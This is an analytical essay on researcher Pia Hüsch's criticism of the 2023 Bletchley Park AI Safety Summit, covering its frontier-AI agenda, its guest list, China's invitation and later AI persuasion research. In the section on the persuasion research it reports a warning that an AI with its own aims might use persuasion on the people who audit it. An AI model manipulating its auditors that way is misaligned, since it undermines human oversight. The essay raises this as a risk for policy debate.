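# Pia Hüsch on the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

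## The summit, and where Hüsch set out her views

The AI Safety Summit was a two-day intergovernmental meeting on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The UK government hosted it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the English country house where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Opinio Juris, 2025) described it as the first high-level international political process to focus on advanced AI models and their safety. At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on AI risk. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, also launched the AI Safety Institute there, a state body for testing advanced models. The government has since renamed it the AI Security Institute.

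Pia Hüsch is a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London. Eight days before the summit opened, she told a committee of MPs that talk of existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, could draw attention away from harm that AI was already doing. She wanted governments to keep talking to one another about AI, though she expected no treaty soon. She favoured putting money and staff into existing international bodies over adding more diplomatic meetings.

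### Why the government called the summit

Sunak was in Washington when he announced the summit on 7 June 2023, the day before he met President Joe Biden. AFP reported in *UK to host world's first AI summit* (2023) that Britain aimed to broker a common approach among countries that would limit AI's "potential doomsday risks" while harnessing its potential. A week later, Defence Online (2023) carried a more practical announcement that countries, leading technology companies and researchers would meet to agree safety measures for evaluating and monitoring the most significant risks. Companies would therefore help to agree the measures as well as carry them out.

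The government set out its full reasoning in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a guidance document last updated the day before the meeting. It argued that models many times more powerful than existing ones might soon appear, that even their developers sometimes could not predict what they would be able to do, and that by default a wide range of people, some of them hostile, could get hold of them. It considered the matter urgent because development was so fast. The government also promised large benefits, from drug discovery to cleaner transport, but said that getting them depended on controlling the risks.

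The summit also had a political motive. Chatham House, in *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023), saw it as Britain's attempt to lead on managing AI risk internationally. The comment was published on 26 October, the day Sunak previewed the summit and the AI Safety Institute in a speech in London. Chatham House predicted that neither the summit nor the new institute would produce a new international regulatory framework. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, called the summit a "bold and risky political move". It doubted whether Britain could lead the world to a position on AI regulation, because Britain had published its own white paper only in March 2023 and was still working out its position. It still thought the summit was making room for international discussion that others could build on later.

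In early September the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, opened formal engagement for the summit, and Sunak's two representatives, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, began talks with other countries and leading AI developers. In October the government held preparatory events with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the trade body techUK and the Royal Society.

### Frontier AI, the objectives and the programme

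The summit focused on "frontier" AI, which the UK government defined as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This definition is relative and sets no threshold of computing power or performance, so the models it covers change whenever somebody builds a better one. The systems that qualified in November 2023 would not qualify in December 2026. Officials conceded that they were still working out where the frontier lay. They also did not rule out including narrow AI, meaning systems built for one specific task, where such a system might have dangerous capabilities.

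Within that scope, the government picked out two kinds of risk. Misuse covered cases such as attackers using new AI capabilities to mount biological or cyber attacks. Loss of control covered advanced systems that stop acting in line with human values and intentions. But in the same document, the government defined AI safety far more broadly, as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, including psychological and economic harms to individuals. Bias and misinformation clearly fit that definition. The government acknowledged them but left them to other international processes and each country's domestic policy. Hüsch's objection to the agenda starts from that decision.

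The government gave the summit five objectives:

1. a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need for action;
2. a process for continuing international collaboration on frontier AI safety, including ways to support national and international frameworks;
3. measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer;
4. areas for joint safety research, including the evaluation of what models can do and the development of new standards to support governance;
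5. a demonstration of how safe development would let people use AI for good around the world.

These are modest aims for an event that ministers advertised in such large terms. None of them required a government to pass a law or sign a treaty. The third comes closest to a demand, but it concerns what organisations should do and does not specify how a state would make them do it. Judging the summit by whether it regulated AI therefore holds it to a goal its hosts did not set.

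The meeting was small, with room for about 100 participants. According to the *Data Policy Digest* (2023) of Connected by Data, a British campaign group, the first day began with a plenary that Donelan opened and King Charles closed. Eight roundtable discussions then took up most of the day. *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, lists four roundtables on understanding the risks of frontier AI and four on improving its safety. This split follows the objectives fairly closely, since the first concerns understanding the risks and the next three concern what governments, companies and scientists might do about them.

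The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, sorted the discussion of risk into four categories in its *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*. The first two were misuse, mainly by people and groups outside government, and capabilities that emerge unexpectedly at the frontier. The third combined "rogue AI" with superalignment, the problem of keeping systems much more capable than humans in line with human intentions. The fourth was safety as AI spreads through society. The discussion was therefore somewhat broader than the two headings in the government's guidance. The fourth category could include some of the everyday harms that the guidance had left to be addressed elsewhere, although the starting point was still the most advanced models.

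On the second day, world leaders and AI companies set out a plan for safety testing, and Sunak launched the institute. The hosts announced two follow-up summits, a virtual one with South Korea planned for six months later and one in France planned for a year later. The UK government closed the meeting with a chair's statement, in which it listed the summit's results under the same five objectives.

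### An international lawyer's approach to AI

Hüsch studied law before she worked on AI. Her RUSI biography, *Dr Pia Hüsch*, lists a first degree in European law from Maastricht and a master's in international law and security from Glasgow. She was also a visiting researcher at McGill University in Montreal and worked in the Brussels office of the German Marshall Fund, an American foundation. Her doctorate, from the University of Glasgow according to 38 North's author page *Pia Hüsch*, examined when low-intensity offensive cyber operations are lawful. These are, roughly, hostile acts in another country's networks that fall well short of war. She assessed them mainly against the international law principles of sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory and affairs, and non-intervention, which forbids a state from coercing another in matters that are the other's to decide.

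At the time of the summit, Hüsch was RUSI's research analyst for cyber, technology and national security. She later became a research fellow, and RUSI's *Cyber and Tech* page still listed her as one in October 2026. She leads the think tank's work on disruptive technologies. AI has since become a larger part of her research. In August 2025 the Istituto Affari Internazionali (IAI) in Rome published her paper *What Does It Take to Be an AI Leader?*, which appears on IAI's *Pia Hüsch* page.

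As a lawyer who works on cyber operations, Hüsch was trained to ask how far old rules apply to new conduct, and she asked the same about AI. Before calling for new law, she pointed out to MPs that existing regulation, such as data protection, already covers several of the risks that concerned her. She also drew on the history of cyberspace for precedents.

An MP asked Bostrom, another witness, about the danger that rival groups of states would regulate AI in incompatible ways. Hüsch added that specialists in her field had long feared a similar "balkanisation" of the internet, but that the extreme version had not arrived. She acknowledged that it had partly happened, citing China's "great firewall", which blocks access to certain websites. But she thought that people exaggerate the contrast between the Chinese, American and European approaches to regulation, since the EU and the United States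 both care about innovation and human rights.

The precedent is useful but limited. The law that Hüsch studied in her doctorate governs how states treat one another, whereas the models on the summit's agenda came largely from private companies. The law of cyber operations also does not settle whether a very advanced system might escape human control, and Hüsch did not claim that it did. She told the MPs that she appreciated concerns about existential risk. She argued about which risks deserved attention, but offered no technical case that the extreme ones were unreal.

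### The hearing of 24 October 2023

This account of Hüsch's views is based on evidence she gave on 24 October 2023 to the Foreign Affairs Committee, the cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises the Foreign Office. The House of Commons published the transcript as *Artificial Intelligence and diplomacy* (2023). Searches of RUSI's site and elsewhere found no RUSI commentary by Hüsch on the summit, though one may exist.

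The committee had planned two panels. The think tank RUSI, in its notice *Artificial Intelligence and diplomacy*, expected the first to cover AI as a tool for foreign ministries and the second to cover the prospects for global regulation in light of the coming summit. The chair, Liam Byrne, merged them on the day, so Hüsch shared the session with three men who had quite different interests, and its first half had little to do with her subject.

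Michael Ambühl, a former Swiss state secretary for foreign affairs, talked about negotiation. His consulting company had tested AI on diplomatic drafting for the Swiss foreign ministry. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote a good draft resolution on human rights and the environment, apart from one mistaken reference to a labour convention. The ministry's experts found no mistakes in an AI-written memorandum on nuclear co-operation in the Gulf, but little creativity. AI offered nothing new on the long dispute between Switzerland and the EU over how to settle their disagreements. Ambühl concluded that AI helps most where negotiations are simple and repetitive. For technical, quantifiable talks he preferred conventional algorithms, because the same inputs always give the same result and everybody can see how it was reached.

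Corneliu Bjola, who studies digital diplomacy at Oxford, sorted a foreign ministry's work by how much AI could add and how much damage an error would do. He considered consular services safe for AI, since the work is repetitive and officials can correct mistakes. He did not consider crisis management safe, and said that a minister who has to defend a decision cannot answer that "the machine told me to do that".

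Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and then director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, joined partway through. His institute had studied the long-term effects of AI for about fifteen years, and he was the witness closest to the concerns behind the summit. He told the MPs that increasingly powerful general AI would bring significant risks, "including some existential risks to the survival of the human species". He said some of the danger came from the technical difficulty of making a system do what its operator intended. But he thought that solving this would still leave questions about how operators chose to use such systems, and what might happen when many systems acting for different people interacted.

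After introducing herself, Hüsch did not speak until the fourteenth question, when Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who had been pressing Bostrom on surveillance and election campaigns, asked whether anyone else wanted to comment on the dangers of AI. She made her criticism of the summit's agenda in her reply. When Seely tried to sum it up as a fear of Big Brother more than of Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, she replied, "Neither Big Brother nor the Terminator."

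Hüsch answered eight of the 28 numbered questions, usually for a minute or two, on subjects including social media companies, Chinese regulation and technical standards. She mentioned the summit directly in only two of those answers, once when she criticised the attention to existential risk and again at the end, when Byrne asked whether the meeting might lead towards a global hub for AI regulation. Nobody asked her about the guest list, and she did not bring it up. Much of her view of the summit therefore has to be inferred from what she said about AI governance in general. Those remarks are reasonable evidence of her outlook, but weaker than a written assessment would be, and short spoken answers leave little room for qualification.

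Hüsch was judging an incomplete plan, because she spoke before Sunak's speech of 26 October and could refer to the AI Safety Institute only as something the government was "rumoured" to be about to launch. Byrne took the final answers in a hurry because the MPs had to leave for a vote.

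## Her criticism of the focus on frontier AI

Hüsch told the Foreign Affairs Committee that recent discussion of AI, including the preparations for the summit, had concentrated on existential risk. She thought that big technology companies were encouraging this emphasis, and that it could lead people to overlook existing risks. Bob Seely had asked about manipulation and election interference, and Hüsch told him that both were already happening, though AI might change their "scope, scale and tempo".

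She then listed the short-term risks: bias and discrimination in decision-making, loss of privacy, data theft, security risks, misinformation and disinformation, manipulation, and ethical concerns. She said current regulation could already address these, and gave data protection as an example. The list helps explain why she answered "Neither Big Brother nor the Terminator" when Seely offered her that choice. For example, a lender whose software wrongly rejects applicants from one ethnic group does harm, but this involves neither a surveillance state nor a hostile machine.

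Her second answer was to Brendan O'Hara, who had sat on an earlier committee that investigated disinformation. He asked whether governments were about to repeat with AI the mistake they had made with social media. Hüsch said yes. She said governments had failed to regulate the platforms early, disinformation had spread, and companies were now dismissing the integrity teams that might have countered it. She saw "a certain irony" in taking advice from the same companies not to regulate further.

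### How much of the agenda was about extinction

Her description of the preparations fitted the summer of 2023 better than late October. In PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government's AI Safety Summit*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, said the original proposal was "very much about existential risk and biosecurity", but the government had since extended it to risks such as misinformation on a scale that could affect democratic institutions. The day after Hüsch gave evidence, the government published its analysis of frontier AI. According to Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, the analysis covered risks including market concentration, disruption to jobs, disinformation, cyber attacks and loss of control.

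In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), given on 26 October, Sunak began with chemical and biological weapons and terrorism, then discussed cyber attacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse, and ended with the possibility of humanity losing control of AI. He called this last risk the most unlikely, said people need not lose sleep over it, and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that the consequences would be so serious that leaders had a duty to act, especially when many of the biggest developers were themselves giving the warning. Although the Institute for Government had doubts about the summit, it agreed that governments should attend to unlikely but severe risks.

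This is a sound reason to give extreme risks some attention, but it doesn't establish how much. Bostrom gave MPs a better reason for putting them before an international meeting. He said that some uses of AI can affect all of humanity wherever they happen, and that when many developers compete, a safety regime is only as strong as the least scrupulous of them. His example was a language model that helps somebody make a biological weapon. A country can't protect itself from that by regulating only its own companies, though it can do a good deal by itself about biased hiring software. He also warned the committee against judging the risks by current systems, because systems 18 or 24 months later might be very different.

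Bostrom did not dismiss current harms either. He told Seely that anyone with access to people's messages could already use AI to work out their political views, and that a campaign could write a separate message for every voter. Seely thought that meaningful use of AI in elections was years away, a view that neither Hüsch nor Bostrom shared.

Davies and Birtwistle (2023), in *Seizing the 'AI moment'*, pointed out a different problem with the word "frontier": nobody had an agreed way of deciding whether a model was at the frontier, and some people in the industry claimed no model then in use qualified. A definition of safety based mainly on extreme risks could therefore leave every existing system outside international governance. They also argued that risk depends heavily on where people use a system, so a model far behind the frontier can do unexpected harm in a new setting. I find the second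 point more serious for the summit's agenda. A vague boundary matters less in the programme of a two-day meeting than in a law, but even a clearer boundary would have missed harm from older systems.

### What the companies stood to gain

Hüsch gave the committee no evidence that technology companies had fostered the talk of existential risk, and nobody asked her for any. Others had the same suspicion. The French think tank IRIS wrote in *Bletchley Park AI Summit global concertation and smart lobbying* that the agenda could seem biased towards the industry giants. Peta Masters worried in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) that leading developers had an interest in mystifying non-specialists. Michael Frank of CSIS reported that many in civil society saw the summit's narrow scope as a sign that powerful companies had co-opted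 AI safety.

Companies have plausible motives for talking about extinction. It makes their products sound powerful and shifts attention from what the software does now to what a later version might do. It may also lead to rules that suit large firms. Labour's Alex Davies-Jones had warned in July that the big players might dictate regulation in their own favour, PoliticsHome reported.

But Hüsch also accused the companies of advising governments not to regulate further, and the two charges seem to conflict. A company that says its technology might end humanity gives governments a reason to regulate it. The charges are consistent if companies welcomed rules for future models while resisting rules for the products they were already selling. She may well have meant this, but she did not say so.

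The industry was also divided. Ben Brooks, head of policy at the AI company Stability AI, complained at a Royal Society event on 25 October that the emphasis on frontier models narrowed attention to "a small basket of speculative risks", as Computer Weekly reported. Stability AI had its own commercial interests. It was known for releasing models that anyone could download, and CSIS found general scepticism at Bletchley towards such models, because their makers cannot withdraw them once somebody discovers a dangerous capability. Anyone who dismisses companies' warnings about frontier AI because of a commercial motive would have the same reason to dismiss Brooks's criticism.

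An argument can be useful to a company and still be true, but if a company would issue a warning whether or not it believed it, the warning is weak evidence. This is a problem for Sunak, who offered the developers' warnings as a reason to act, and for UKTN's *The AI Safety Summit was a success* (2023), which defended the frontier focus and urged readers to take industry leaders such as Sam Altman, and experts such as Geoffrey Hinton, at their word. Hinton's warning deserves more weight than Altman's because he had left Google that spring, while Altman ran OpenAI. Bostrom's institute had been studying these risks long before ChatGPT existed, so the companies did not invent the concern, though they may have amplified it.

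Later summits give some reason to doubt that extinction was the subject the industry most wanted governments to discuss. Nadesalingam's *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?* argues that safety gave way to spectacle and commercial power after Bletchley, and that organisers sidelined academics. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* similarly says that the Paris meeting turned away from the risks of very advanced AI and towards "boosterism". If both accounts are right, talk of extreme risk declined as industry influence grew, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the companies had depended on such talk.

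### Whether one risk crowds out another

Time at the summit was limited, so spending more of it on one subject left less for others. Gina Neff of Cambridge told the Royal Society event that questions about monopoly and who benefits from AI were not up for discussion. Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit a 'historic moment' or largely symbolic* (2024) quotes Lulu Shi of Oxford, who called it dangerous to concentrate on long-term risks because that led the debate away from what AI was already doing. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, made the same complaint in a speech at the American embassy on the summit's first day. She described an elderly man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?"

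The harms were real. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, told PoliticsHome that British public bodies were already using AI and automated decisions in ways that exposed people to error and bias on a massive scale. But none of these critics showed that attention to extreme harms had reduced work on existing ones. Evidence of this could include a regulator that lost staff or a bill that ministers dropped to make room for work on extreme harms. The closest evidence is the £100 million that the government put into its Frontier AI Taskforce, which concentrated on public safety and global security, but it's not clear that the money would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination.

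Davies and Birtwistle wanted a broader agenda than the government's, but they wrote that this "need not be a zero-sum game". Testing a system before release and holding its developer accountable can help with many kinds of harm. Researchers on extreme risks did not ask for exclusive attention either. *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, published by CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, says that a focus on frontier AI must not detract from work on concrete harms. Hüsch's warning seems right about the summit's own programme, but as a claim about AI policy in general it was a reasonable worry with little evidence behind it.

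### Existing law and the problem of manipulation

Her brief remark about existing regulation is truer of some risks on her list than of others. Data protection law is well suited to dealing with data theft and the misuse of personal information, but it is much less useful against misinformation. No one seemed to have worked out where existing rules fell short, and Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science and technology committee, was asking the government to publish a "gaps analysis". In September 2026, George Balston argued in RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* that Britain still needed to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to models that anyone can download.

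Manipulation is the hardest case for her claim, and researchers now know much more about it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament among them, professional canvassers, and elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare.

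| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters still fell 4.1 points short of the AI. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers restricted it to human speed and messages of about 50 words. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without those limits and about 12 with them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants were poor at noticing which claims were false.

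In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person over the control group, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

Hüsch's phrase about scale and tempo looks perceptive given these results, since much of AI's advantage came from how quickly and how much it wrote. But data protection does little about a chatbot that persuades a stranger with many claims about public policy, because it can do so without that person's private data.

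The effects also faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the attitude experiments again five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They could not detect any lasting effect on donations either. Participants had agreed to a paid study and typically talked for 14 minutes, which a campaign would struggle to get from ordinary voters.

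Warnings are also a fairly simple remedy for part of the problem. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested them on 60 British policy issues, chosen because AI had already proved persuasive on them. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on every issue, by an estimated two points or more, while a plain label made little difference. Regulators could require such a warning, which supports Hüsch's view that governments can act on current harms, but doing so would take a new and specific rule.

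### Where frontier risks and current harms meet

Sunak had warned that criminals could use AI for cyber attacks, and there is now evidence that they do. Balston's commentary for RUSI cites a Google threat report of May 2026, which described criminals preparing to attack many targets at once through a software flaw unknown to the software's makers. AI had very probably helped to develop their method. The summit's hosts were therefore right to take AI-assisted cyber attacks seriously in 2023. The case is much weaker evidence about the risk of human extinction, and anyone citing it for that purpose needs further argument. It also does not clearly favour the government over Hüsch, since her own list included security risks and data theft.

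It is just as hard to say whether the persuasion research concerns frontier risks or current harms. Hackenburg and colleagues tested leading models of their day, and they warn that a system with its own aims might use its persuasive ability on the people who audit it. By 2026 it had become difficult to separate frontier risks from current harms, as both the summit's guidance and its critics had tended to do.

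### From voluntary promises to state laws

The comparison with social media can support either side. If governments' mistake was to wait until the damage was obvious, studying dangerous capabilities before they arrive is a way to learn from that mistake. Sunak could fairly say he was doing this. He told his audience that only the developers were testing their models and that governments should not rely on them "marking their own homework".

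He then declined to rush into regulation, because he favoured innovation and doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for a technology they did not yet fully understand. Hüsch's criticism is strongest on this point, because government testers can find a dangerous flaw but, without a law, depend on the company to fix it. She had seen social media companies abandon voluntary safeguards. Davies and Birtwistle had argued in September that governments should accept voluntary commitments only as a first step and quickly make them mandatory, with strong penalties.

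Two American states have since gone some way towards this. *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), an article by the payments news site The Paypers, describes their laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The revenue threshold also gives officials a clearer criterion than the word "frontier" did in 2023.

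Both states have accepted Hüsch's point that promises are not enough, but they have applied it to the developers of frontier models. The focus on frontier risk that she distrusted has therefore not kept those companies unregulated.

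## The guest list and China's invitation

Many people who objected to the summit's agenda also objected to its guest list. A government that wants to discuss biological weapons and loss of control will invite those who build or study the most advanced models, and may see little reason to invite a trade union. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023), Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives, said the list was short because Bletchley Park was small and the hosts wanted a focused discussion. The hosts would divide the places among ministers, company chiefs, academics and civil society.

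The UK government's list, published just before the summit, named 120 governments and organisations. It included 27 governments besides Britain's, seven multilateral bodies such as the UN, 40 companies and industry groups, and 46 names under "academia and civil society". The governments were more varied than usual. CSIS counted nine, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, that belonged to none of the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that 20 of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) noted that governments from the Global South attended but few non-government bodies from the region did. The exceptions included Argentina's National University of Córdoba and Nigeria's Rise Networks.

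### The complaint from civil society

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners told Sunak in an open letter that he had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. Cantwell-Corn (2023) announced the letter in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* on behalf of its organisers: Connected by Data, the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents 48 British unions. The signatories called civil society's involvement "selective and limited". Kate Bell of the TUC said that AI was already influencing who got hired and fired, yet working people were not included in the discussions.

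The guest list had 46 academic and civil society names against industry's 40, but this does not fully answer the complaint, because most of the 46 were universities, national academies and research institutes. They also included the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a research funder that the British government had set up, and Cohere for AI, the research arm of a company on the industry list. The list included no trade union, nor did it include Amnesty International, Liberty or Privacy International, which had all signed the letter.

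The government invited some of its critics, including Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, both of which the letter's organisers named among its supporters. It also invited the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. The government therefore did not shut civil society out, but "selective and limited" is a fair description. The missing groups knew most about harms such as unfair dismissal by algorithm, which resemble the discrimination on Hüsch's list of short-term risks. Her criticism of the agenda lends their complaint some support, though she did not make that complaint herself.

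### The quarrel over inviting China

The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, announced China's invitation in September 2023. The timing was awkward because police had arrested a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act, one of several security rows with Beijing that The Independent mentioned. Cleverly argued that Britain could not protect its public from AI while excluding one of the leading AI nations. James and Young of Reuters quoted him summarising China policy as protecting British institutions, aligning with partners and engaging where this served the national interest.

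Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to him in October asking him to withdraw the invitation, as Forrest and Devlin (2023) reported in *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and a tool for national security, and had already used technology to oppress millions of people. She pointed out that Oliver Dowden, by then deputy prime minister, had earlier decided to remove the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G network, and thought the same concerns should have shaped the guest list. She also said no reasonable person would expect China to abide by anything agreed at such a summit. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said the government's stance "smells of appeasement".

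Sunak replied in his speech of 26 October that there could be no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers, though he admitted he could not be certain China would come. Bob Seely, who had questioned Hüsch two days earlier, called the invitation "broadly good news" even though he wanted a tougher line on Beijing. He accepted that China might look at what everyone else was doing and then go its own way, but he did not want to shut it out before the conversation had started.

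The AI minister, Jonathan Berry, defended China's invitation on safety grounds. He told City A.M. that it would not be safe to have one Chinese method of managing frontier risks and another for the rest of the world. He also promised that ministers would discuss only safety and not technical advances, which Britain would share only with allies. The two are harder to separate than he suggested, because explaining how to test a model for help with biological weapons also reveals something about what models can do. Still, a two-day meeting of ministers and executives was unlikely to reveal much of technical value.

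Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) acknowledged that the invitation might appear to contradict Britain's warnings about Chinese technology. It still favoured cautious engagement, partly because China was among the most capable countries in AI and had already written detailed rules for emerging technologies.

### Wu Zhaohui's speech and the second day

China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology, who spoke at the opening session. According to NBC DFW, he offered more dialogue on AI safety "with all sides" and support for an international mechanism with broad participation. China Daily reported that he also presented the Global AI Governance Initiative. Xi Jinping had introduced this set of principles two weeks earlier, a day after the US tightened export controls on advanced AI chips. The initiative calls for countries to cooperate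 on governing AI and opposes "unilateral coercive measures", which Chatham House took as a reference to the US controls.

Wu's speech had a similar double purpose. Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, quoted Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, who noticed two points of friction with the United States. Wu said every nation had the right to develop and use AI, which Drexel took as another reference to the chip controls. Wu also defended the open release of models, which benefits China but which some in the West were turning against.

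Accounts differ on whether Wu attended Sunak's session on the second day. Before the summit, Forrest and Devlin had reported that Britain would not invite Chinese officials to that day's meetings. Britain described the session as a small group of "like-minded" representatives, did not list China among them, and left Wu out of the public handshakes and the group photograph. But Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reports that Wu's ministry said the next day that he had been there. A British spokesperson would not comment on individual countries.

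Reuters set out several possible reasons for the silence. Dowden had said it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions. China had not backed the day's agreement on testing AI models, and its ministry would not explain why. Wu was also junior to the other participants, so protocol may have played a part.

The day after China signed the Bletchley Declaration, Sunak told reporters that some people had opposed inviting China and others had said Britain would never reach an agreement with it. "Both were wrong," he said. But Truss had predicted that China would break its word, and its signature did not answer that objection.

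### What Hüsch said about dealing with China

When Liam Byrne raised the prospect of a global regime for AI regulation, Hüsch told the Foreign Affairs Committee that it was "pivotal" to talk to other countries, even though the talks might not produce much at first. She did not say whether Britain should have invited China, but she mentioned China's new initiative and warned that China and Russia had been very successful at using the UN and similar platforms to pursue their own aims when states discussed regulating cyberspace. She implied that the same could happen with AI if other countries did not foster the conversation.

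Brendan O'Hara then asked how democracies should respond if China was already writing the rules and countries in the Global South were accepting them. "I wouldn't be so passive," Hüsch replied. She agreed that China had moved first, but said its rules so far covered specific matters, such as generative AI and the techniques behind deepfakes, and were meant to protect social order and the regime's stability.

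She observed that Chinese officials, like British ministers, spoke of limiting risk while leaving room for innovation and growth, but that the two governments counted different things as risks. For example, the Chinese government might see a chatbot that criticised the ruling party as a threat to social order, while the British government might see it as ordinary political speech. Phrases about sovereign equality and social stability could also appeal to other governments, especially less democratic ones. Hüsch advised adding specific details to vague principles so that everybody could see where the differences lay. A statement that AI should be "people-centred" would then have to address, for example, whether police may use AI to identify protesters.

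Wu's speech a week later fitted her description well. RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) quoted him promising AI for good "on the condition of ensuring social security". The phrase seems to mean the security of society here, rather than pensions and benefits, its usual British meaning. The Chinese delegation also called for mutual respect, equality and a larger role for developing countries, according to Belt and Road Portal's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*.

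Her advice would make agreement harder, because countries agree more easily on vague principles than on details. A British proposal on police surveillance would probably have kept China from signing anything at Bletchley. China's refusal would matter less if the proposal were mainly meant for third countries deciding whose rules to follow. Hüsch did present the approach as a way to counter Chinese proposals, so the dialogue she wanted was partly a competition for influence.

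This may seem to conflict with her view that people exaggerate the contrast between Chinese, American and European regulation. Her argument works well for the EU and the United States but is much weaker for China, because her examples concerned only the first two and she offered no similar reassurance about China.

### Truss, Bjola and Bostrom

Truss and Hüsch both thought the Chinese government's approach to AI was closely tied to state control. Truss concluded that Britain should work with allies, and Hüsch that it should argue with China over the details.

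The cyberspace precedent does not fully settle this in Hüsch's favour, because Britain could choose whom to invite to Bletchley. China and Russia are members of the UN, so nobody can keep them out of its debates, and other countries gain nothing by staying silent there. By inviting China, Britain gave Wu another platform on which to promote Xi's initiative and complain about American policy, and Truss could have cited his speech as evidence for her position. But China had launched the initiative before the summit and could promote it elsewhere. Excluding Wu would have denied him one speech, but it would also have removed any chance to find out what China would accept.

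Corneliu Bjola, the Oxford scholar of digital diplomacy, gave the committee the strongest argument for working with like-minded states. O'Hara had asked about a two-tier system, in which Britain would work more closely with friends than with regimes that act in bad faith. Bjola favoured forums such as the G7 and the EU-US Trade and Technology Council because their members share values and political understandings. He also stressed that a good agreement achieves little unless somebody implements it, and he warned of a split between authoritarian and democratic digital orders. The summit's second day, as Britain presented it, resembled the upper tier of such a system.

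Nick Bostrom saw advantages in countries trying different AI rules, because they can learn which ones work. But he wanted minimum standards everywhere for AI that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, and thought that China, like Britain, did not want to spread that ability. He proposed a narrow requirement that developers show, before releasing a model to the public, that it would not help with such weapons.

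Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative made a similar argument to Henshall. He recalled that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons while they were still rivals. Drexel was less hopeful, saying American diplomats often complained that China put its wider contest with the United States ahead of common interests such as climate and biological risks.

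Bostrom's point is the best reason for having invited China. But Wu's defence of open release and China's absence from the testing agreement both concerned the measure Bostrom wanted. Two governments that fear the same weapon may still disagree about what their own developers should give up to prevent it.

### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

China took more interest in AI safety after the summit. In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, Singer (October 2024) called AI safety one of the few openings for British cooperation with Beijing. By 2025, China had its own AI safety body, CnAISDA. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced it to years of work that began with a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, and counted senior Chinese figures' attendance at Bletchley as part of that history. The invitation may therefore have done some good that Truss did not foresee, though it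 was one influence among several.

In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, described the new body as equivalent to other countries' AI safety institutes. But Britain's institute is a single state body that tests models, whereas Fu describes a government-backed network through which many organisations share knowledge and take part in international dialogue. A foreign official seeking a partner for joint testing would need to know which member runs the tests and whether it may share the results.

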